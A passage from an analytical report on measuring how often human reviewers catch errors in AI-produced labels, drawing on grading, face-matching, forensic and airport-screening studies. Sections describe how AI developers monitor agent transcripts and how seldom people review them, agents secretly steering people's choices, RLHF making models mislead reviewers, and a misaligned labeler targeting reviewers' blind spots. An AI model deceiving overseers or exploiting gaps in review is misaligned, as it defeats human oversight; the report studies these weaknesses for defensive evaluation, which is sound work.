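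The proposed mark was always wrong by three points. A list beside the work showed which of its five answers were correct, so the teachers could find the fair mark by counting. With four correct answers the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. With one correct answer the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one:

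| Proposed mark of 5 | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The gap would have been three points if a teacher had left the proposed mark alone, and zero if the teacher had fully corrected it. On average, about half or more of the error remained after an experienced professional had checked the mark with the marked answers in view. This happened under both names, which means that much of the problem had nothing to do with AI.

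Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when the marks were attributed to an algorithm rather than a colleague. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the gap was 0.30 points larger under the algorithm's name (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which Goulas and colleagues report as a 22% increase. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%.

For lenient marks, the difference between the two names was not statistically significant, but the interval is wide (−0.63 to 0.41 points), so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks remains possible. In a model that combined both groups, the effect of the algorithm's name did depend on the direction of the error. Reviewers may therefore handle scores that are too high differently from scores that are too low, so anyone who plants errors among AI scores should include both.

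A mark is a kind of label, but these results do not give a catch rate. An average gap of 1.5 points would result if half of the teachers kept the 5 and the other half changed it to 8, or if every teacher noticed something was wrong and changed the mark to 6.5. In a spot-check where reviewers can only accept or reject, the catch rate would be 50% in the first case and could be 100% in the second.

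Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to the teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. The evidence for this is weak. The teachers rated the grader's competence only after entering their own mark, and some may have adjusted the rating to justify that mark. They also rated the human grader as more competent than the algorithm in both situations, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. It therefore seems unlikely that they deferred to the algorithm because they thought it more competent than a colleague.

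The algorithm's name had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology. The effect was small, and could have been zero, among teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree or were less confident with technology. This resembles the finding that people who like AI miss more of its errors. But the intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the experiment does not establish that young or technically confident teachers are worse checkers.

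*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered plan for another experiment, which may come closer to measuring a catch rate. It will measure how often teachers follow or override an AI's advice when the advice is accurate and when it is not. It will also test whether explanations and information about the context help teachers tell good advice from bad.

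### Does expertise protect against wrong labels?

Professional knowledge does not seem to help people catch every kind of error, though it should help with errors like the one in the JetBlue table, which people could catch only by understanding the rules. DHInsights, a news site on digital health, reports an experiment in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked after an AI had classified the patients by their sensitivity to it. In one version, patients recovered at the same rate with or without the treatment, but the doctors failed to notice that it was useless. They also appeared to be no better than lay people at identifying the AI's classification errors. The experiment measured the doctors' beliefs about the treatment, not whether they would have rejected a particular patient's label.

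Experts can also rely on a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the case. On average, seeing the predictions did not improve their performance. The experiment studied how radiologists use advice in a diagnosis and did not test whether they catch planted errors. But someone who discounts a machine's advice in general will probably reject more of its labels, both wrong and correct.

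Experts' catch rates could therefore be higher or lower than those of the paid online workers in the emissions experiment, so an organisation can't infer its reviewers' catch rate from their job titles. The one reviewer in Guo's ImageNet study rejected 10 of 14 known errors, close to the two-thirds average, but that sample is too small to draw conclusions from.

### Labels with no settled answer

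Measuring a catch rate requires a list of wrong labels, and for some tasks nobody can write one. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied one such task in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They asked online workers to label 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic for themes such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. There were 20 possible labels, and an excerpt could have several or none. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

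One group worked unaided. Others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list attributed to AI, or already highlighted in the form they filled in. Each person worked in only one condition.

Majorities of people who couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions chose about 40% of the labels it suggested. Majorities who could see them chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The share of suggestions that all five people chose rose from 8% without assistance to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

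We can estimate a catch rate from these numbers only if we assume that the unaided majorities were right. In that case, 60% of the suggestions were wrong. Majorities who saw the suggestions rejected at most 19% of them, so they caught less than a third of the wrong ones, even if every suggestion they rejected was wrong.

That calculation is only as reliable as its first assumption. When Schroeder and colleagues gave 19 excerpts from the New York conversations to 15 people, agreement on the labels was low to moderate. A person considering 20 themes unaided may easily overlook one that applies. If a suggestion draws attention to that theme, accepting it corrects the omission. The data don't show whether people who accepted a suggestion gave in to a wrong label or recognised a correct one.

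A comparison with another model also leaves it unclear whether GPT-4 or the people were right. Schroeder and colleagues obtained labels from Llama, a model from a different company, and compared the sets of labels using an F1 score. This score combines the share of a model's labels that match a reference set with the share of the reference set that the model found, with 1 as a perfect score. Against the majority labels of unaided people, GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama scored 0.44, but Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. Both models may have detected themes that people overlooked, but they may also have misinterpreted the themes in the same way.

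The experiment does show that a review can make a model look better than it is. GPT-4 scored 0.79 instead of 0.47 when the same suggestions were judged against the labels of people who had seen them. A company that evaluates a model against human-reviewed versions of the model's own labels would see this improvement and might take it as proof of quality.

The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. By majority vote, reviewers working without suggestions found that people spoke of basing their decisions on data in only four of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. Reviewers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list found it in 19, also by majority vote, which tied it for the second most common.

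Even for a task like this, an organisation can plant errors on the items where people agree. Schroeder and colleagues checked whether workers understood the task by using excerpts on which at least 13 of 15 people had given the same answer about a label. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between those with and without AI suggestions. So a worker can pass a test on clear cases and still follow the model on unclear ones. A catch rate from errors planted on clear items would be weak evidence of how the same worker handles the rest of the data.

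### What AI developers have disclosed

AI companies also have people review the work of the AI agents that write code and run experiments for them, though most of this review is automatic. An AI monitor reads the record of an agent's work, called a transcript, and flags anything that looks harmful. People then look at a small selection of the flagged transcripts. The monitor's flag is a kind of label, but to check it, a reviewer has to judge a long sequence of actions rather than a category or a number.

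At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues compiled from the company's reports. AI systems filter and summarise these transcripts, and people then review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people see about one transcript in a million, or fewer. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the company's reporting implies that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of internal coding work reach a human reviewer.

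Because so few cases reach a person, each mistaken dismissal matters more. Yet neither company appears to have published a catch rate for these reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company says it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". They also report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

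Anthropic had described a similar limit a few months earlier. In a clarification added to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company said that adversarial tests of its monitoring had covered one key component and not the full system. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that monitoring after the fact now covered most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. More activity therefore gets some form of review, but this does not show how well people judge the cases that reach them.

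In a related Anthropic trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents secretly favoured one of the options they presented to people, who chose that option 86% of the time. The trial concerned research decisions, not labels. The 86% is not a miss rate, because the favoured option was not necessarily a bad one and some people would have chosen it without any influence.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend a test in which companies plant flaws throughout their agents' activity, such as a code change that gives attackers hidden access, and report the share that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers identify. They address the proposal to policymakers, who could make this figure part of a reporting standard for the companies building the most advanced AI.

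This measure would show how well the whole system works, but on a literal reading it could hide poor human review. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws and its monitors flag 900 of them. People review 100 of the flagged cases and wrongly dismiss 30 as harmless. Those 30 don't count as missed because the monitors flagged them. Only the 100 unflagged flaws count, so the reported miss rate is 10%. It would still be 10% if the reviewers had dismissed all 100 cases they reviewed.

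Counting the human step separately would solve this. In the example, reviewers caught 70 of the 100 planted flaws that reached them, a catch rate of 70%. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest something similar for decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. The company would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and report the share that people override.

Such a test is slow when people review few cases. If they review 50 a week and 2% are planted, they see one planted case a week, and collecting the 81 needed for a margin of ±10 points would take more than a year and a half. Raising the planted share to 20% would cut this to about eight weeks, but the company would then have to add ten planted cases a week to its reviewers' workload or leave ten real ones unreviewed.

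## Are planted errors as hard to catch as real ones?

If reviewers reject 70% of the planted errors in a test, it does not follow that they reject 70% of the native errors they see. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The 70% is close to the reviewers' long-run catch rate on errors like the planted ones.
2. The reviewers treat a planted error as they would treat any other label.
3. The planted errors include the same kinds of error as the native ones, in the same proportions.
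4. Within each kind, the planted errors are as hard to catch as the native ones.

Planting enough errors reduces the effect of chance on the measured catch rate, and hiding them well keeps reviewers behaving normally. Neither precaution helps if the planted errors are unlike the ones the AI labeler makes.

The overall catch rate is an average over kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is:

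c = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of errors of the first kind, and c₁ is the catch rate for that kind. Suppose an AI labeler makes 100 errors, 60 of them easy to see and 40 hard, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. They catch 54 + 8 = 62 errors, so the catch rate is 62%. An organisation that planted only easy errors would measure 90%, and one that planted equal numbers of each kind would measure 55%.

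Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. According to Litvak, the most important limitation of that work is that the planted errors may not resemble real ones. Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers.

### Planted and real errors compared

Two 2026 studies each tested their reviewers on both planted and real errors, but the reviewers were automated systems, not people. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, examined software that decides whether to show or withhold a language model's answers to questions about a database. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, such as a made-up table or the wrong time window, with 60 errors of each kind. The software withheld 70% to 100% of the answers with planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers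 the model had produced by itself. The software also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so even the 43.7% overstates how well it detected real errors.

The designers built the checks to find faults they had anticipated, and the planted errors were examples of those faults. The model's own mistakes were often of other kinds. For instance, it rarely invented a table. The same gap could appear with human reviewers if the person who plants the errors works from the reviewers' checklist.

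Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted contradictions in papers from AI conferences and gave the papers to AI systems that write peer reviews. The best system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in the papers' main claims. When given papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, the same system raised a concern similar to the error in 26% of cases and named the exact error in 16%.

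Some of that difference probably has other causes. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning papers, and some withdrawal notes were too vague to compare with a review. But human raters who read 50 of the planted contradictions found that 34% did not fit the sentences around them, which could have made them easier to spot.

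### Why planted errors tend to be easy

People who plant errors have to be sure the labels are wrong, and errors that people can be sure of are often easy to see. Using only items on which experts agree unanimously removes the ambiguous ones, where AI labelers probably make many of their mistakes. Guo required two relabelings of ImageNet to agree, which excluded more than two-thirds of the images whose original label at least one relabeling had judged wrong. Many of the excluded images may have been labeled correctly, but they probably also included the real errors that are hardest to catch.

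Forensic science shows what such a rule would exclude. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a 2023 test in which firearm examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One came from a different type of firearm, and 98% of examiners correctly ruled it out. On the other three, examiners wrongly declared a match 19% of the time, correctly ruled one out about a third of the time and otherwise called the comparison inconclusive. A test designer who insisted on expert agreement would have kept the easy bullet and thrown out the three hard ones. The test provider could include them because it knew which gun had fired each bullet.

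Test providers and test takers also benefit from easy tests. Error rates on the same provider's firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier. A labeling contractor that tests its own reviewers would have a similar incentive to make its tests easy.

Planted errors that copy the AI labeler's typical confusions can still be easier to catch than real ones. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) trained a language model on labeled text and measured the probability the model assigned to each label. The probability was very low for wrong labels chosen at random and for those chosen to match the usual confusions between categories. Human annotators' real mistakes were much harder to tell apart from correct labels.

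The likely reason is that annotators make mistakes on particular items, not on random members of a category. Suppose an AI labeler often calls beagles foxhounds. Labeling a random photograph of a beagle "foxhound" copies that mistake, but the labeler may make it only when the photograph is blurred or the dog is half hidden. A reviewer would struggle with those photographs too.

### Planted errors can also be too hard

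Designers have a lot of control over how hard a test is. Litvak's first batch of errors was too basic to challenge the AI reviewers much, so Litvak replaced it with subtler errors, some made by deleting text. The same systems would have had a far higher catch rate on the first batch.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. They instructed the contractors to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to catch than ChatGPT's own, so a catch rate measured on the planted bugs would have been too low for the natural ones in that comparison.

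However, those natural bugs all came from answers in which a person had already pointed out a clear problem, so they were easier to catch than average, as McAleese and colleagues note. ChatGPT's undetected bugs may have been as hard to catch as the planted ones, or harder. An AI reviewer trained for the project found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

### The errors left at stricter settings

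The face recognition experiment by Edakoth and colleagues used pairs of people that real software would have matched wrongly, which avoided the difficulty of inventing realistic errors. The software gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong matches.

The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on about nine million pairs of photographs of people whose identities they knew. They sorted the wrong matches into three bands. The lower-security band contained pairs that an algorithm would match when set to allow one wrong match per 1,000 comparisons of different people, but not when set to allow one per 10,000. For each algorithm, they took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, with one substitution to avoid showing the same person twice. Each of the 801 untrained volunteers judged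 pairs from only one algorithm.

| Security band | Wrong matches per comparison of different people | Wrong matches that people rejected | d′ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 91.5% | 1.81 (1.72–1.91) |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 90% | 1.70 (1.62–1.78) |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 79% | 1.24 (1.16–1.31) |

The medium rate is calculated from the published d′ and the 67% of real matches that people accepted. The miss rate more than doubled, from 8.5% in the lower band to 21% in the higher band. Nearly all of the increase came between the medium and higher bands, and the d′ intervals for the lower and medium bands overlap. The result fits a prediction in an earlier study, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, that strictly configured software would rarely make wrong matches,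 but that people would find them much harder to detect. The mistakes such software still makes are pairs of people who look very alike.

How often people missed errors also depended on the algorithm, although all four were about equally accurate. In the higher band, the published d′ and criterion values imply that people missed about 29% of one algorithm's wrong matches but about 17% of those from two of the others. So an organisation that switches to an equally accurate AI labeler can't assume its reviewers will catch the same share of errors.

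The percentages depend heavily on the design. Each algorithm contributed only its three most similar wrong matches per band, so a random selection would probably have been easier. The volunteers might also have accepted more wrong matches if they had seen the software's verdict. The decline between bands is more reliable than any single rate, because the same people judged pairs from all three bands in one sitting.

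Edakoth and colleagues also compared their results with an existing face-matching test, whose makers had selected pairs using an open-source algorithm, expert review and novice ratings. That test had a d′ of 1.64 to 1.75, so its pairs were easier than the errors left at the strictest setting. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, found a similar difference in passport screening. When software picked the possible matches from a large database, participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, which was notably worse than in earlier face-matching studies, and trained passport officers did no better than students.

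### Planted errors go stale

As an AI labeler improves, its obvious mistakes may disappear first, as they do when face recognition software is made stricter. Suppose a new version of the labeler in the earlier example fixes 50 of the 60 easy errors but only ten of the 40 hard ones, leaving ten easy and 30 hard. Reviewers who catch each kind at the same rate as before will catch nine of the easy errors and six of the hard ones, so their overall catch rate will fall from 62% to 37.5%.

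A planted set made for the old version would still give a catch rate of 62%. The data would be better overall, because missed errors would fall from 38 to 25, but an organisation that relied on the old catch rate would expect to miss only about 15 of the 40 errors. An update could instead fix subtle errors and leave careless ones, and the old planted set would then understate the reviewers' catch rate.

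Errors can also become more convincing without becoming rarer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that people misjudged whether a model's programs were correct 31.3% of the time before this training and 45.7% after it. On question answering, their error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with one reward model and from 42.9% to 58.5% with another. These rates include correct answers that people rejected, so they are not miss rates, but people also accepted wrong answers substantially more often after the training.

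The experiments tested answers rather than labels, but a labeler that explains its choices could develop the same problem if developers train it on its reviewers' decisions. The training would reward it whenever reviewers accepted a wrong label. An organisation should therefore make new planted errors whenever it retrains or replaces the labeler, changes the labeling rules or starts labeling a different kind of data.

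### Errors chosen by an attacker

An average catch rate assumes that errors occur in their usual proportions. An attacker, such as a misaligned AI labeler trying to corrupt a reward model, could make only the kind of error that reviewers miss most. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, those errors were figures that broke the task's rules. People rejected 31% of them, compared with about two-thirds of wrong figures on average. The lowest catch rate for any kind of error is therefore a better estimate than the average of how often reviewers would catch errors in a deliberate attack.

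The lowest catch rate may be too pessimistic an estimate for errors chosen by an attacker. The attacker has to know or guess what reviewers miss, although seeing which labels reviewers reject would help. The errors that are easiest to hide also may not serve the attacker's purpose. If the lowest rate is too pessimistic, the right figure lies between it and the average.

The measured catch rate may also be too high, because the organisation may not have planted the kind of error its reviewers miss most. All seven errors that no AI system caught in Litvak's test were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that it disclosed all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that the statement was missing. If Litvak had only altered text, the systems together would have caught every planted error, and the results would not have revealed this weakness.

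Chance also affects the lowest catch rate. Suppose there are eight kinds of error, reviewers catch 70% of each, and the organisation plants 30 of each. The lowest of the eight results will typically be about 58%, even though all eight kinds are equally hard to catch. The organisation can check whether the lowest-scoring kind is really harder to catch by planting a new batch of it and using only the second result.

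### Making planted errors more realistic

The AI labeler's own past mistakes can be planted as real errors on the items where the labeler went wrong. But if reviewers caught those mistakes the first time, the collection contains too few hard ones. In the example with 100 errors, the 62 that reviewers caught consist of 54 easy ones and eight hard ones. Other reviewers of the same ability would catch about 81% of that collection, although they catch only 62% of all native errors.

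Past mistakes are therefore a fairer test if they were found without relying on ordinary reviewers. Experts could examine a random sample of labels in full, or the organisation could compare old labels with records that arrived later. Chong and colleagues suggest another source of errors for datasets that several people have annotated. They take an item whose label is well established and replace that label with one from a dissenting annotator, so the planted error is one that someone found plausible for that item. The same could be done with wrong answers from several AI labelers, if experts have settled the right answer.

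Another approach is to stratify the planted errors by planting a fixed number of each type at each level of difficulty. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did this with 357 errors in 30 scientific papers. They used four types of error, each in a subtle, a clear and a blatant version. The reviewers were again AI systems, and most caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. On the astrophysics papers, the language model GPT-5.5, given a one-sentence prompt, caught 80% of numerical errors but only 22% of misrepresented citations.

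Stratified results show where reviewers are weakest. If the labeler's mix of errors changes, an organisation can also use them to update its overall catch rate by putting new weights into the formula for c, as long as errors within each type have not become harder. But the weights have to come from an expert audit of native errors, and the test needs many planted errors. With an expected catch rate of 70%, it takes 972 to estimate the rate for each of 12 combinations to within ±10 points. The difficulty levels are also partly guesswork. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that a "subtle" error of one type may not be as hard to detect as a "subtle" error of another, and that their types may not match naturally occurring errors.

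To test how well reviewers would catch a deliberate attack, the best planted errors are probably those written by people told to make them convincing, like the bugs in McAleese and colleagues' study. Such errors take skilled people a long time to write, and they would tend to understate how well reviewers catch ordinary mistakes. An organisation could use a small set of them to prepare for attacks and use past mistakes to estimate the everyday catch rate.

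A simple way to check how hard planted errors are to catch is to give them to people who don't know the subject. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes fingerprint tests on which professional examiners did exceptionally well, but it later turned out that people with no formal experience could answer many of the items too. If novices catch nearly as many planted errors as the reviewers do, the errors are probably too easy for measuring how well reviewers catch hard ones.

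### A check that needs no planted errors

The two-person variant of Mills's estimator, known as capture–recapture, can help show whether planted errors are realistic, because it uses only native ones. Two reviewers check the same labels without seeing each other's decisions, and experts confirm which of the rejected labels are really wrong. Suppose there are N native errors and the reviewers' catch rates are c₁ and c₂. The first catches n₁ = c₁N errors and the second catches n₂ = c₂N. If catching an error is independent for the two reviewers, the number that both catch is m = c₁c₂N. Then

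N ≈ n₁n₂ / m, and c₁ ≈ m / n₂.

The second formula gives the first reviewer's catch rate as the share of the second reviewer's confirmed catches that the first also made.

This is valid only if the reviewers work separately. Scurich and Albright describe a study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. A second reviewer who can see the first one's verdicts will tend to repeat them, which increases m and makes the estimate of N too small.

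Even reviewers who never communicate may miss the same hard errors. If each reviewer independently catches 90% of the 60 easy errors and 20% of the 40 hard ones among the same 100 native errors, each catches 62. Both catch the same 60 × 0.9² + 40 × 0.2², or about 50, errors. The estimated total is then 62 × 62 / 50, or about 77 errors instead of 100, and each reviewer's estimated catch rate is 81% instead of 62%. If both reviewers have the same average catch rate c, and the chance of catching an error varies between errors with variance v, the estimated total is the true number times c² / (c² + v). It is correct only when v is zero, meaning all errors are equally hard to catch.

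Mistaken rejections have the opposite effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) calculates the size of this effect when one list is complete and correct. If a fifth of the entries on the other list are false, the estimate is 25% too high.

Software engineers have long used capture–recapture to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) evaluated several versions in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* and recommended one that allows some defects to be harder to detect than others. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* reports that, for naturally occurring defects in requirements documents, estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. The second result departs from a common belief, mentioned by Walia, Carver and Nagappan (2008)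 in *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates*, that the method underestimates defects but improves with more inspectors.

Extra reviewers help only if they notice different things. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. Human reviewers may share fewer mistakes than AI judges do, but an error they all miss will not appear on any of their lists.

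Shared blind spots make the capture–recapture estimate, m / n₂, too high, so it is a rough upper limit on the true catch rate for native errors. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors but the estimate for native errors is only 81%, and both samples are large enough, the planted errors are too easy to catch. If the two figures agree, the planted errors may still be too easy, because neither figure accounts for the native errors that both reviewers missed.

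## Do reviewers learn to recognise planted items?

Reviewers who realise that an item is a planted error can reject it without judging the label. Suppose an organisation plants 100 errors. Reviewers recognise 20 as tests and reject them all. They take the other 80 for ordinary labels and reject 56. The measured catch rate is 76%, but the rate for those 80 is 70%. Reviewers cannot catch native errors by recognising them as tests, so the 76% overstates how well the review protects the data.

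Recognising planted items could even make the data less safe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that airport screeners might look for signs of a test rather than for weapons. Similarly, a label reviewer who notices that planted items come with short explanations might pay less attention to labels with long ones.

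### Clues that an item is a test

Reviewers may remember a planted item they have seen before. Someone who checks 500 labels a day, 2% of them planted errors, sees ten planted errors daily, so a set of 100 lasts two working weeks before items start to repeat. Colleagues can also spot planted items by telling each other what they have seen. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that crowd workers who cooperate can identify gold questions when the set is small and reused.

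The content may also look unnatural. An AI labeler that explains its choices usually has a recognisable style, and an explanation that a person writes for a planted label may not match it. Format and timing can be clues too, for instance if a document is two years older than the rest of the batch or tests always arrive on the first Monday of the month.

Immediate feedback makes all these clues easier to learn. Airport software notifies screeners as soon as they catch or miss a projected threat, which gives them practice but also shows them what tests look like.

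### Projected threats at an airport

Riz à Porta and colleagues studied how realistic these projected threats look. They first interviewed nine screeners. Five said the software sometimes positioned a threat badly, for example so that it seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. Four mentioned scenes no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. None had noticed a sound or delay from the computer.

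Another 51 screeners then rated 600 images from the X-ray machines at their own European airport. At least 12 people rated each image on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted a flaw as present if the average rating rounded to five or more.

| Screeners' judgement | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Threat in an unlikely place | 17% |
| Threat at an artificial angle | 15% |
| At least one of these two artefacts | 24% |
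| Unrealistic scenario | 26% |
| An artefact or an unrealistic scenario | 34% |
| Threat looked artificial in general | 14% |

Screeners saw an artefact or an unrealistic scenario in 8% of the images where the threat was in a bag, but in 65% of those where it lay among loose items in a tray. A crowded bag has more places where a threat looks believable, because an X-ray image often doesn't show which object is on top.

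Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this rate probably overstates how often screeners would catch real ones, partly because a gun in plain view is easy to spot even for a screener who doesn't recognise it as a test. They still consider the rates useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

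The ratings show which images looked unrealistic, not which ones screeners recognised during a shift. The raters had spent an hour learning about artefacts, knew that every image contained a projected threat, and could press a button to outline it. Screeners at a checkpoint have none of this help, so they may notice fewer flaws.

Screeners might also recognise images that the raters found realistic. Over a year, the airport's software showed each threat picture an average of 376 times, so some screeners may have known certain pictures by sight. An image that seemed realistic on average may also have looked fake to one person. When one screener thought a threat had the wrong colour or size, the others mostly disagreed, but that screener might still have recognised the image as a test.

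### Blind samples in a forensic laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center analyses evidence mainly for the city's police. Since 2015, quality staff who work separately from the analysts have submitted samples with known answers as if they were evidence from real cases. The center has counted how many of these tests its analysts recognised. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme.

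The staff first studied the packaging, offence types and wording of genuine requests. For each invented case, they got a number from the police records system, took a name from a fake-name website and chose a real Houston street. For a drink-driving case, they bought blood with a known alcohol level, removed the supplier's label and sealed the tubes in a standard police kit. For drug cases, they eventually used real drugs that the police were about to destroy.

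The samples then went through the police property room, where they received ordinary barcodes. Requests for analysis carried the names of real officers who had agreed to this. The staff told each officer about the test case so that the officer would recognise it if an analyst phoned with a question.

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the staff submitted 973 test samples, and analysts completed 901 of them. Forty of the 901 were second opinions on firearms evidence, and the examiners knew about the special procedure in those cases. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 samples as tests, or 5.9%.

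| Type of work | Completed | Discovered | Share discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Blood alcohol and drugs | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Small details revealed the tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality staff started writing with their other hand. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. Two analysts who worked near each other received parts of the same drug sample and noticed their readings were almost identical. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. A firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection.

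Analysts received a gift card for correctly identifying a test and explaining how they knew, and lost a dollar for a wrong guess. The reward encouraged them to report their suspicions, which helped the staff improve later samples, but it also made analysts much more alert to the programme. The 5.9% could be too low if some analysts did not report their suspicions. It also includes at least one lucky guess, by an examiner who thought a gun "smelled familiar" although she had never examined it.

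The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory, so recognising some samples did not hide a poor score on the rest. Even so, in one case a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the laboratory added another check. Unlike label reviewers, who judge an answer already on the screen, the analysts produced their own results.

The laboratory made some of its firearms tests difficult on purpose, for example by using guns that mark bullets poorly or pairs of guns of the same class. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 test cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021, in which examiners decided whether bullets and cartridge cases had come from the same gun. Examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but 225 of 558 determinations with a known answer (40%) were inconclusive.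 The inconclusive share was 74% when the items came from different guns.

The laboratory accepts an inconclusive verdict if the marks are poor, so its perfect record does not mean that examiners always reached the right answer. Neuman and colleagues describe the examiners as unaware of the tests. But by the end of 2018, examiners had discovered that three of the first 25 completed firearms cases were tests, so a few of the 51 cases may not have been blind.

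### Declared tests and blind tests

In a declared test, people know which items are tests. Comparing their results with those of a blind test on similar items shows how much better people do when they know. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study by LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues, who sent laboratories some declared samples and others that resembled routine work. On the blind samples, the laboratories more often missed things that were there and more often reported things that were not.

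Later studies of medical and drug-testing laboratories gave similar results. In *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (1982), Boone, Hansen and colleagues sent test samples through the same channels as real patients' samples and found that good results on declared tests sent by post did not necessarily mean good routine work. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988), Davis, Hawks and Blanke tested 50 laboratories with both declared and blind samples. The laboratories appeared to miss more drugs in the blind samples, but the researchers had serious difficulty running the blind tests and comparing the two sets of results.

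A test can also lose its secrecy by accident. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has testers pose as passengers and try to carry fake bombs and other threats through airport checkpoints. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the TSA decided in 2015 that earlier results from one of its testing programmes were unreliable and probably too high. It did so after an outside contractor ran the same tests as local airport staff and screeners did worse on the contractor's.

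The TSA then sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the tests that local teams were running. In an April 2019 report, GAO compared the results over three six-month periods. In each period, screeners at checkpoints caught fewer threats in the headquarters tests than in the local ones, and the gap was larger than the TSA's limit. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit, perhaps because those screeners don't see who brings the bags. The detection rates are classified.

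Auditors found ways that screeners could have known about the local tests. At one airport, the official in charge routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because officials used the same bag every time. Screeners passed every local test the auditors watched but failed many headquarters tests. However, about 80 local teams built their own fake threats, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

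The same could happen in label review if team leaders run the tests. They may warn their reviewers without meaning to, for example by asking everyone to be especially careful that week.

### Correcting the catch rate

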